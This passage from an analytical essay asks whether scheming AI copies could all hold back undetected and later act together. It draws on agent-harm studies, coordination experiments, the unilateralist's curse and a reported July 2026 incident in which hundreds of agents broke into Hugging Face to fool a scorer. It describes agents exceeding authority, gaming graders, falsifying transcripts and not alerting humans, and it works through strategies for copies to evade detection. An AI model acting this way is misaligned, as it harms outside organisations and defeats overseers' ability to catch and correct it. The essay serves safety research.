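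From these results, Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That may be true of most failures, but their measure, the share of error due to variance, is a poor guide to rare, deliberate misbehavior. If a task has two outcomes and a model behaves well with probability a, its total squared error is 1 − a and its variance is a(1 − a), so the share due to variance is a. A model that misbehaves once in a million runs therefore has 99.9999% of its error attributed to variance, even if it followed a careful plan throughout that one run.

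### How often does the outcome change?

Several studies have repeated the same agent tasks and found variation between runs. None of them tested a model known to have a strategy of waiting, so this variation is not evidence of lapses from such a strategy.

Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University built 108 tests from 96 reported incidents. Each test places an agent in a situation with the hazard blamed in the original report, and nearly all have a control version without it. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek ran each version three times. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of control runs. Most of the real-world incidents in the catalog involved no attacker. An agent had done what its task asked for and missed an ordinary danger, so these were mostly errors with no strategy behind them.

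A harm rate of 25% could mean that every run has a one-in-four chance of going wrong, or that a quarter of the situations always go wrong. The results are closer to the second. Differences between tests explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models only 2%. Wang and colleagues also reran 15 of the tests at least 30 times each with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. The model never caused harm in five of them and always did in four. In the other six, it caused harm in 12 to 28 of 30 runs.

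When the team ran ten of the tests in two commercial coding products, each product caused harm in 3 of its 30 runs (10%). All six cases came from the same test, which each product failed in all three of its runs.

The second large study, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested whether agents stay within the authority a user gives them. In one example, a user asks for suggestions about which emails to delete, and the agent deletes some itself. The researchers wrote 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases and tested four models with two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model, effort and harness.

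Each task was run only once under each combination, so we can't tell from the 19.2% breach rate how much was due to chance and how much to circumstances. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times under all 24 combinations, which gave 720 sets of three runs. In 24.3% of the sets, the model exceeded its authority at least once. That figure would have been about 47% if every run had an independent 19.2% chance of a breach, and 19.2% if the three runs in a set always agreed. The actual result is much closer to full agreement, assuming that breaches were about as common in these 30 tasks as in all 286. For example, the result would fit if the chance of a breach on each run were 100% in 12% of the sets, 50% in another 14% and zero in the rest.

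In the most serious case, agents acted against real people and organizations. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 tests of how well seven models could attack two simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet, across 10 of the runs. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

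| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in 34 of its 43 runs. The other nine are weaker evidence that random sampling decided the outcome than nine independent runs would be, because the runs were not simple repeats. There were two networks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. Some agents also found and reused accounts and material that earlier ones had left online, so one run could make the next more likely to go wrong.

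This suggests that sampling usually changes how a model reaches an outcome but not the outcome itself, though in a minority of situations the outcome can also differ between runs. Three or even 30 repeats provide little evidence about rarer changes.

### Why many steps could make attempts very rare

A serious attempt at misbehavior takes many steps. A model that wants to copy its weights to an outside server might have to find them, get access to them, find somewhere to send them and hide the transfer. Even if an unlucky token starts the attempt, a model that prefers restraint can stop at any later step.

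Let s be the chance that a run starts an attempt, k the number of further steps it needs, and r the chance of continuing at each of those steps. The chance that a run completes all the steps is s × r^k. Suppose that one run in 10,000 starts an attempt and that it takes 20 further steps:

| Chance of continuing at each step (r) | Chance that a run completes all steps | Average number in a billion runs |
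|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 870,000 | 1,150 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 82,000 | 12,000 |
| 0.95 | 1 in 28,000 | 36,000 |

The result differs by a factor of more than 300,000 between the top and bottom rows, even though starts are equally common. If a model is as likely to turn back as to continue at each step, random lapses will almost never produce a complete attempt. This is a strong objection to any forecast that goes straight from "the model sometimes samples a bad token" to "the model will sometimes try to take over".

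The objection is weaker for small violations. Using a password without permission takes only a step or two, so the model has little chance to turn back. A large attempt may also break a clear limit early, and then it counts as an attempt even if the model soon abandons it. A billion runs would contain 100,000 starts. With r at 0.5, about 3,100 of those would get through five further steps and about 98 through ten, but probably none through all 20.

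The formula also assumes that r is the same in every run. Suppose that 90% of starts are stray choices with r at 0.5, while the other 10% have r at 0.95 because something in the context has led the model to go ahead. The average r is then 0.545. With that average, the formula gives a start about a 1 in 190,000 chance of reaching the end. The true chance is about 3.6%, nearly 7,000 times higher, and almost all of the completed attempts come from the persistent 10%. The completion rate therefore depends mostly on how common persistent runs are, which the average r doesn't show.

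### Do models correct a deviation or carry on?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who revisited 208 harmful runs, stopped each one just before the first harmful step, and had the same model choose that step again five times. They classified only 14 runs as rare slips, in which the model usually chose something else when it tried again. In most of the others, the harmful choice was a stable response to the context. Sampling may have helped create that context earlier in the run, but resampling the harmful step would seldom have led the model to a harmless choice.

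This experiment started from runs that had already gone wrong, taken from tests with only a few runs per model, so it would tend to pick up common failures and miss rare ones. A lapse that occurs once in 10,000 runs probably wouldn't have been in the sample.

The models often failed to stop because they didn't recognize that anything was wrong. GPT-5.6-sol, acting as a judge, reviewed 164 harmful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agent never named the hazard in its own text before acting, even in the 64 runs where a tool had already returned evidence of it.

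Wang and colleagues found that plain warnings reduced harm. They chose tests that a model had usually failed, with harm in 85% to 98% of runs, and added a note after every tool result that stated the hazard and its consequence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in only 1 of 40 runs, and for the other models harm fell to 62% or less. Neutral notes of the same length had little effect, and repeating the rule in the user's message left harm at 67% to 80%. So models can avoid harmful steps they would otherwise have taken, but they did so much more reliably when a note spelled out the danger. In 42 of the 208 resampled runs, however, nearly all by Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model kept choosing the harmful step despite a warning immediately before it.

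Zhang and colleagues found that agents committed breaches at nearly the same rate with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high effort (19.1%). The rate should have fallen more if extra reasoning gave agents more chances to catch themselves. The effect differed between models, with GPT-5.6 Sol's rate falling from 17.0% to 13.9% and Claude Sonnet 5's rising from 16.2% to 19.6%.

Agents in that study could also ask the user at any time. In 1,002 of the 1,315 runs with a breach, the agent never asked, and in another 214 it asked only after the first breach. The breach rate was 14.0% in runs where the agent consulted the user before finishing the task and 21.6% in the rest. The difference may arise because asking keeps agents within their authority, or because more careful agents ask more.

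A long run gives an agent time to reconsider. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that arrange medical care for patients, for instance by scheduling appointments. In runs that breached permission but still achieved everything the task required, the first breach came at a median of 42% of the way through. Rule-breaking runs were also longer, at 80 steps compared with 56, so the agents were not simply taking shortcuts. Reading the rule about consent made only a modest difference, with permission breaches in 29% of runs where the agent had read it and 39% where it hadn't.

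The AISI incident is the clearest example of carrying on. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent had an obvious opportunity to stop. Instead, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI believes the agent was trying to complete its assigned task but can't yet say how far the agent thought the situation was fictional. Whatever it believed, its chance of continuing at each step must have been high in that run.

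### Would a restrained model turn back more often?

The agents in these studies mostly had no reason to turn back, because the harmful step served the task and they either missed the danger or gave it too little weight. A model that is deliberately waiting knows what it is hiding and what it would lose if discovered. If a stray token made it start something rash, it would easily see that continuing was a mistake. Its r could therefore be far lower than the accident studies suggest, which is the best reason not to apply their results directly to a scheming model.

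The outcome is different if the randomness affects the model's judgment. Suppose the model happens to conclude in one run that nobody is watching and it is time to act. Each later step then fits the plan already in the context, so the model has no reason to see it as a mistake. It would stop only if it reconsidered its conclusion or found evidence against it. Such runs would be the persistent minority in the earlier example. They could account for nearly all completed attempts even if they were a small share of those started, though nobody has measured that share.

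A first step can also change whether waiting is still better. In the earlier comparison between acting now and waiting, waiting was better as long as the risk of losing the later chance stayed below 95%. That risk might have been 50% before the slip. If the slip leaves evidence that people are almost certain to find, the risk could rise above 95%, and a copy that had been right to wait would now do better to continue. If the copy can easily undo or hide the slip, it would lose little by going back to waiting. A low r is therefore most plausible for steps that leave no trace.

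## Can copies of one model all hold back without talking to each other?

A misaligned model can stay hidden only if every copy holds back. If developers catch one copy misbehaving, the others may lose their chance to act later. Most copies have to decide whether to wait on their own, because they work for different customers on different machines and can't send each other messages.

### Hubinger's case for easy coordination

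Hubinger thought the copies would all hold back. In a 2020 essay, he argued that AIs with similar structures should find it very easy to cooperate, especially if they have the same weights. Misaligned copies would want the same outcome, so they could all wait for the best moment and then act together. People would find it much harder to recover if all the copies acted at once than if only one did.

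His argument removes one reason for acting early. If a rival AI could strike first and take away the opportunity, a deceptive AI might make an attempt that it expects to fail. But if both AIs have the same aim, a victory by either is equally good for both, so they have no reason to race.

The critic who debated Hubinger replied that the same argument would predict coordination among humans, who are also very similar to each other and still fail to coordinate. Hubinger answered that AIs would be far more alike than humans. That is plainly true of copies with identical weights, but the critic had another objection that applies even to identical systems.

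### Aims that refer to the copy itself

Copies may have what philosophers call indexical aims, which refer to whoever holds them. If training gives a model the aim "I should keep running", every copy has the same aim in words, but each copy's aim is to keep a different process running. Copies that work loyally for two competing companies could conflict in the same way. Hubinger agreed that AIs would have some indexical aims, at least insofar as they adopted the aims of their users.

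The earlier comparison between acting now and waiting shows that even slight concern for other copies can make waiting the better choice. Suppose a copy will stop running when its current conversation ends, so it can't take part in any later attempt. It has a 2% chance of success if it acts now, other copies will have a 40% chance later, and it values their success at a fraction s of its own. Ignoring other risks, acting now is worth 2% and waiting is worth s × 40%, so the copy should wait if s is above 5%. If it cares only about its own success, it should act before the conversation ends, however poor its chances.

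But a model might take "I" to mean its weights rather than a single process, in which case every copy counts as itself and s is 1. Nobody knows which meaning a capable model would settle on, or whether it would settle on the same one in every conversation.

Selfish copies might still hold back if each expects the others to reason as it does. For example, two copies might do well if both wait, although either could gain a little by acting while the other waits. A copy that treats the other's choice as fixed will act, but one that expects the other to reach the same conclusion will compare "we both wait" with "we both act", and wait. Yudkowsky has suggested that advanced AIs could use this kind of reasoning to cooperate even when their goals differ and they can't communicate.

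The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts this would be so easy. In his report *Scheming AIs*, he considers a model that hides a flaw in some code so that a later model can use it to escape. The earlier model hopes that the later one, which has different goals, will share the power it gains. But the later model may not exist yet, and once it has escaped it can refuse to share. The deal works only if the earlier model can predict that the later one will share, and if the later one shares because it understands that the earlier model's help depended on this prediction.

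Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky assumes too quickly that AIs could make such deals. Vastly superhuman systems might manage it, but he is unsure about systems only somewhat more capable than humans, in a world humans still control. He worries more that AIs will have similar values by default, because then they wouldn't need a deal. His doubts therefore weaken Hubinger's argument only a little if the copies share an aim about the world, but much more if each copy mainly wants something for itself.

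### Does fine-tuning break the likeness?

Companies often adapt a model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The critic expected fine-tuning to make models' aims diverge, since developers would use similar algorithms but very different data.

Hubinger replied that a sufficiently general model can already do all the jobs its customers need, so fine-tuning mostly specifies which job it should do. He didn't expect this to change the model's underlying aim. When the critic asked whether this argument applied to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, Hubinger said he meant systems that pursue an aim of their own fairly coherently. He was unsure about this condition, and his argument is much weaker for a model whose aims are a loose collection of habits.

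Carlsmith thinks different fine-tuned versions of one model might have much in common, but that training may also shape their motivations so strongly that they differ from each other more than human values do.

A fine-tuned version has different weights, so it is a different model, and differently trained systems raise separate problems. Copies with identical weights avoid those problems, but their contexts still differ. Each copy has its own instructions, documents and conversation, which can affect what it wants as well as what it believes.

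### Waiting together is easier than acting together

Hubinger's argument depends on copies all holding back and then all acting at once. Holding back is much easier to coordinate. A copy that waits just does its assigned work, as training has taught it to do. It doesn't need to recognize a signal or know the date, how many other copies exist or what they are doing.

Waiting is also a natural focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option that stands out so clearly that people choose it without discussing it. The copies could misbehave in many ways and have no obvious reason to all pick the same one, but each can wait by doing its assigned job.

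To act together, the copies need a shared trigger. A date works poorly for copies that have no reliable clock or whose conversations end before it arrives, and a public event can trigger only the copies that read about it. If the copies choose different triggers, some will act before the rest, and people will see those early attempts. So even if all the copies managed to hold back, their attempt to stop waiting could still give people a warning.

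### How often do isolated copies choose the same answer?

Several experiments have tested how well isolated copies agree when no option is the obvious default. *Self-Coordinated Deception in Current AI Models* (2025) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, to make up an excuse for late homework. Each model answered the prompt 100 times. A second version of the prompt said that other copies would receive the same request and told the model to give the answer most of them would give.

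| Model | Share giving the most common kind of excuse | Same, when told to match other copies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 75% |
| o3 | 66% | 91% |

The copies of o3 agreed fairly well in their excuses without being told to, and very well when told to try. GPT-4o, which sorted the excuses into kinds, counted "family responsibility" and "family emergency" separately, so the 39% agreement figure may be too low.

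Even 91% agreement would be far too low for a secret joint plan. If 91% of a million copies chose the same date to act, 90,000 would choose a different one. If half of those chose an earlier date, 45,000 copies would act before the main attempt.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The options for one question were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

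The researchers' agreement score is the chance that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice gives a score of about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options gives 5. The table shows average scores when players simply picked an option and when they knew they would earn points only by matching a partner.

| Players | Amsterdam, picking freely | Amsterdam, trying to match | Nottingham, picking freely | Nottingham, trying to match |
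|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Meta's Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Alibaba's Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

Without trying to match each other's answers, the models agreed much more than people did, but trying to match helped the models much less. On one question about which prize to win, people's score rose from 1.46 to 4.33 when they tried to match, while the models' score fell slightly, from 2.80 to 2.71. Extra reasoning didn't help the models either. With more reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option on the list, which is a poor way to match a partner who may see the list in a different order.

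Each model row combines answers from two or three related models, so copies of a single model might agree more closely. The models are also fairly old, and o3's rise from 66% to 91% suggests that some models can deliberately converge much better than these did.

Much of the agreement seems to come from shared habits. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes between choosing the first answer that comes to mind, choosing the answer most likely to come to the other player's mind, and choosing an answer that would stand out to anyone trying to coordinate. Copies can match by the first method without thinking about each other. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), which tests coordination between fully isolated copies, suggests that when they converge, it is probably because of tendencies they acquired in training.

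Shared habits might be enough for the copies to hold back, since they only have to keep behaving as they were trained to. Those habits are less reliable for choosing the same moment to act, because even the order of a list can change a copy's answer.

### When the most optimistic copy decides

Copies wouldn't need to exchange messages or have a set date for acting if they all followed a rule such as "act only when success is likely". But each copy would have to judge for itself whether success was likely, and some would judge wrongly.

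*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyzes this problem for people and countries. In one example, twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, so the climate changes for everyone. When any member of a group can act alone, the member with the most optimistic estimate decides what happens. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

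In their model, N agents each estimate the value of an action and act if their estimate is above zero. Each estimate is the true value, V, plus a random error. If V is negative, each agent's chance of acting by mistake is p = 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the probability that the error is at most x. The chance that at least one agent acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for repeated runs of a model. If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts by mistake 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

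The agents in this model all want the same thing, and each is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. The average of many such estimates is usually close to the truth, but the highest estimate gets further from it as the group grows. Hubinger's argument relies on copies having identical aims, but the curse applies even when they do.

Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which any one member of a group can spoil a plan that needs everyone. In Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses. A misaligned model's plan to wait can fail in the same way if a single copy doesn't hold back.

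Suppose a million copies each estimate the prospects of an attempt and act if the estimate exceeds a fixed threshold. If the threshold is five standard deviations above the true value, a given copy has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of overestimating by enough to act. If the copies' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is still about 25%.

The chance of an attempt depends on how many separate judgments the copies make. If each of the million copies handled 100 runs a day and judged the prospects afresh in each, they would make 36.5 billion judgments in a year. With the same threshold, about 10,000 of those would lead to an attempt. To bring the chance of any attempt during the year back down to 25%, the threshold would have to be about 6.7 standard deviations above the truth.

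### Could copies correct for the curse?

Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. The agents can share their information and reasoning, or each can adjust its own judgment to allow for the curse. They can also follow a rule that gives the decision to the group or to one member, such as a majority vote or "the tallest person decides".

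Isolated copies can't pool information or vote. They also can't easily put one copy in charge, because they have no agreed way to tell which copy that is. But each can raise its own threshold for acting, much as a careful bidder at an auction bids below their own estimate because the highest bid often comes from someone who has overestimated the value. A copy could likewise ask how good the prospects of acting would be if every other copy had assessed them and decided to wait.

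Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best threshold for acting when the true value averages zero and both it and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single agent should act on any estimate above 0, while each of two agents should require an estimate above 0.54, and each of four an estimate above 1. The same calculation for a million agents gives a threshold of about 4.9, so even a huge group needs only a moderate increase. In the earlier example, raising the threshold from five to six standard deviations above the truth cuts the chance of an attempt from 25% to 0.1%.

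*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the simple version of the unilateralist's curse applies only to irrational agents, because rational agents would not generally act on their own belief alone. But rational agents may or may not stop acting mistakenly as the group grows, and they would do far better with a majority vote.

*Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) covers the case most like that of copies. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. If the agents have exactly the same aim, the best rule they could all follow is an equilibrium. If one agent could improve the result by breaking the rule, all of them could improve it by each breaking the rule with some small probability, so it would not have been the best rule. If the best rule is a cautious threshold, then copies with a shared aim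 have no reason to abandon it once they have all adopted it.

To choose the right threshold, each copy needs to know how many others there are, how large their errors tend to be, and that the others are following the same rule. Copies can know that they follow the same rule more easily than people can, because they have the same weights. A copy may not know whether there are ten thousand others or ten million, but the best threshold only rises from about 3.8 to about 5.3 between those numbers.

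A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes errors follow a bell curve, which makes extreme errors vanishingly rare. Suppose one context in ten million, such as one containing a convincing forged document, makes a copy wrongly certain that it will succeed. A million copies in separate contexts then have about a 10% chance of making an attempt. Raising the threshold doesn't reduce that chance, because it only stops copies that are unsure.

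Bostrom and colleagues suggest another rule that might help with such cases. An agent following it acts only if it thinks that most of the agents able to act would vote to do so. The rule suits copies because each can ask what a typical copy would conclude. If one copy reads a document claiming that nobody is monitoring the system, it can recognize that the others haven't read the document and would vote to wait.

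A copy can also go wrong by reasoning that the others have the same weights and must therefore agree with it. It then treats its own mistake as the agreement of a million copies. Bostrom and colleagues mention that agents might overestimate how far others share their views, but expect the rule to reduce the curse somewhat even then.

Copies could also hold back by leaving the decision to act partly to chance. Suppose each copy that thinks the moment has come acts with a probability of only 1 in 1,000. In the example with a million copies, the chance of a mistaken attempt falls from 25% to about 0.03%. Once half of the copies correctly conclude that the moment has come, about 500 of them still act. This method requires a model that can reliably act with such a low probability.

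This kind of caution delays an attempt that needs many copies. Suppose the true prospects improve each month by one standard deviation of the copies' errors, and each copy's error stays the same. The most optimistic of a million copies will cross any threshold nearly five months before the typical copy does. The copies could set the threshold so that the most optimistic one acts at the right time, which would be ideal if one copy can carry out the attempt alone. If the attempt needs most of the copies, they would have to wait nearly five months longer. With a 12% monthly risk of losing the opportunity, they would lose it during that wait almost half the time.

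### Shared errors make attempts rarer and larger

The calculations so far treat each copy's errors as independent, but copies with the same weights probably make many of the same mistakes. If training gives a model the false belief that its developers rarely read their logs, every copy starts with that belief.

We can split each copy's error into a part that all copies share and a part that is its own:

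error = √r × S + √(1 − r) × Z

S is one random number for the whole group, Z is a separate random number for each copy, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The number r is the share of the error variance that the copies have in common. The total error has the same standard deviation whatever r is, so r changes how likely the copies are to act together but not a given copy's chance of acting, which stays at 1 in 3.5 million.

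For a million copies with the threshold five standard deviations above the truth, the results are:

| Share of error variance in common | Chance that any copy acts | Average number acting, if any do | Median number acting, if any do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 1.2 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 in 61 | 17.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 in 7,200 | 2,070 | 6 |
| 99% | 1 in 350,000 | 100,000 | 300 |
| 100% | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 million | 1 million |

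As with clumps of dangerous contexts, the average number of attempts stays at about 0.29, counting the cases in which nobody acts, but the attempts come in fewer, larger events.

The average of 2,070 in the 90% row can mislead because a few very large events account for most of it. When any copies act, about six or fewer do so half the time, but more than 1,000 do so about 8% of the time. Small failures are still the most common events in that row, although the chance of any event has fallen by a factor of about 1,800.

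As people use a model more, each new run is another chance for a private error. The shared part of the error, S, belongs to the model, so another billion runs won't draw a new value of it. A new value comes with a new model, or with new information that reaches many copies at once. A year of good behavior can therefore show that private errors are rare while giving little evidence about whether all the copies have misjudged something together.

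Nobody has measured how many of a capable model's strategic errors its copies would share. The accident tests by Wang and colleagues, in which harm depended mostly on the situation, offer a rough guide for ordinary mistakes. Copies seem to share much of their error when they face the same situation, but may share far less when their situations differ. All the copies working under one customer's instructions could therefore make the same mistake while the rest keep waiting.

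The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* treats correlated behavior among agents as a reason to worry more about sudden turns by large groups of them, even if the agents don't pursue a misaligned goal in other contexts. Some of that correlation can come from agents influencing each other, which isolated copies can't do.

The mix of private and shared error probably also depends on what the copies are judging. A copy relies mostly on its own context to judge whether it can use a particular password unnoticed, so mistakes about small violations should be largely private and lead to scattered attempts. Judging whether AIs could now defeat human efforts to stop them depends much more on beliefs that all copies acquired in training. Mistakes about a takeover should therefore be rarer, but when one occurs, many copies are likely to make it together.

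## What happened when about 1,200 agents could talk to each other?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each one to work alone, but some found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nearly all the attackers were copies of one model. The incident shows what many copies did with the same opportunity once they could discuss it. Because they could talk, it doesn't test whether copies that can't communicate can all hold back.

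Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behavior comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, so the METR and Redwood reviews are the same work. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board. OpenAI chose which dates the review covered and could remove confidential details from the text.

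The counts are estimates. The transcripts were so long that METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although copies of that model had joined the attack. METR noticed that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently only as experiments.

### From a broken test to a real attack

The test was a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and about 5% were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off its filters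 against cyber misuse for the test. OpenAI maintains in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its production guardrails would have identified the incident as unsafe.

On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything.

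The agents could have passed just by submitting those flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, but the agents spent the next several days trying to fool one, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

The work was fairly well organized. One agent with an unusually large budget took over the first agent's notes and began assigning jobs. METR estimates that this agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it.

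On July 10, an agent found working login details for Hugging Face accounts. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read data it wasn't authorized to see. Another agent did the same and posted instructions. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. By July 13, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Early on July 12, many runs stopped at the same moment, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified. METR suspects that some outside process ended them but doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) used an OpenAI conference talk to reconstruct how the company discovered its own part in the attack. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the login details its agents had used, and learned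 that Hugging Face had already done so.

### Who joined, and who didn't?

With 700 attackers among 1,200 agents, or 58%, the copies seem almost evenly divided. The picture changes when we ask which agents were running at the time:

| Group | Size | Share known to have joined |
|---|---|---|
| All agents in the test | At least tens of thousands | A few percent at most |
| Agents that used the board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
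| Agents active during the attack that had been on the board for at least four hours before it | 533 | Over 90% |
| All other users of the board | About 670 | Between a quarter and a third |

The last row is a subtraction from METR's figures, which don't break down what the 500 or so non-joiners did. At most about 50 of them belonged to the group of 533. The other 450 or more had finished before the attack, reached the board shortly before it began, or arrived later. Late arrivals usually joined quickly, so most of these agents had probably stopped running before the attack began.

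METR mentions that a small fraction of agents stayed focused on their own tasks, and it describes only one that refused outright to take part in the attack. The tens of thousands of agents that never used the board may not have heard of the attack, but METR studied only agents that used the board.

Most of the agents that were present joined, so these numbers don't look like rare lapses from a policy of restraint. If each of the 1,200 agents had had a 1% chance of joining, about 12 would have joined. Copies given the same opportunity did make different choices, but the split was very uneven. Some of the 90% may have taken part only briefly.

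Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol may have been less willing to join the attack than copies of the research model. They account for about 10% of the transcripts that mention the board but only about 5% of the attackers, which would mean they joined about half as often. The difference may also just reflect when the copies were running.

### Did any agent argue for holding back?

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. The agent that refused concluded that another agent was doing something malicious and that it should stay away. But METR quotes only this agent's reasoning and describes no message from any agent urging the others to call off the attack.

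Most agents that had doubts went ahead anyway. One acknowledged that the break-in was out of scope but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another had gained the ability to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided that using it would be wrong, but it kept using login details it had no right to.

In the clearest case of one agent restraining another, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this might count as social engineering (manipulating a person into helping with a break-in), so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan, and the first dropped it. The agent that objected to manipulating a person had apparently been willing to break into a company's systems, since it seems to have been the one that found the login details and the way into Hugging Face.

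The agents had developed rules for claiming jobs, asking others to hold off and vetoing plans. They mostly used these rules to avoid getting in each other's way, and the rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Another noticed that it could use some newly found cloud credentials, saw no message forbidding it, and took that as permission.

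No agent warned a human. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered doing so. Some thought it wasn't their task, while others saw no way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. Some reported what they had seen to the message board instead, as if the board were a proper authority.

### What did the agents want?

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the reasons written by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several. Of these agents, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 wanted broader access to credentials and computing resources. Another reason, given by 25 agents, was that they had received a direct assignment, and 21 mentioned helping other agents.

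Sol classified about 60% of the agents as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or records. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and the two categories overlap because a record of an earlier attempt might also reveal how the scorer worked. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful to share.

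The agents also gave weight to each other's success. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own scores, because the results might help agents that were still working. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that its own score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of agents. The reluctant agent decided to go ahead, though METR couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment.

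This generosity had limits. The agent that had invented one kind of experiment canceled its own experiment at the last minute. It estimated that the experiment had perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling its score and less than a 5% chance of mattering. Recruiters also looked for agents that had little left to lose.

These agents behaved as if s, the value a copy places on another copy's success, was well above zero but below one. This is some of the first evidence about s from how copies actually behave, and it supports Hubinger's expectation that copies will cooperate. But the agents were all taking the same test, so we can learn little from their behavior about whether copies would make sacrifices for a goal years away.

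### What did the messages do to restraint?

Bostrom and colleagues propose sharing information as one remedy for the unilateralist's curse. These agents shared a great deal of information, but this didn't stop them from misbehaving.

Their messages corrected some mistakes. One agent made a confident prediction about the test system from very little data, and others soon showed it was wrong. After a risky experiment apparently ended another agent's run permanently, agents spread warnings on the board and became much more careful about similar experiments. The belief in a strict grader survived because it was harder to check. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so the agent never saw its score.

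A judgment that AIs could now defeat human efforts to stop them would have the same weakness. Copies could discuss it at length, but they could only test it by trying. If they all started with the same false belief, discussion might make them more confident without making them more accurate.

A channel also lets all the copies act on what one copy discovers, and it can spread one copy's error to many others. Suppose each agent that starts an attempt brings in R others on average, and each of those brings in R more. If R is below 1, one start leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) participants, which is two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the attempt can keep growing until no agents are left to join. A model that is very unlikely to start an attempt could therefore still produce a huge one, because a copy that would never start an attempt might join one.

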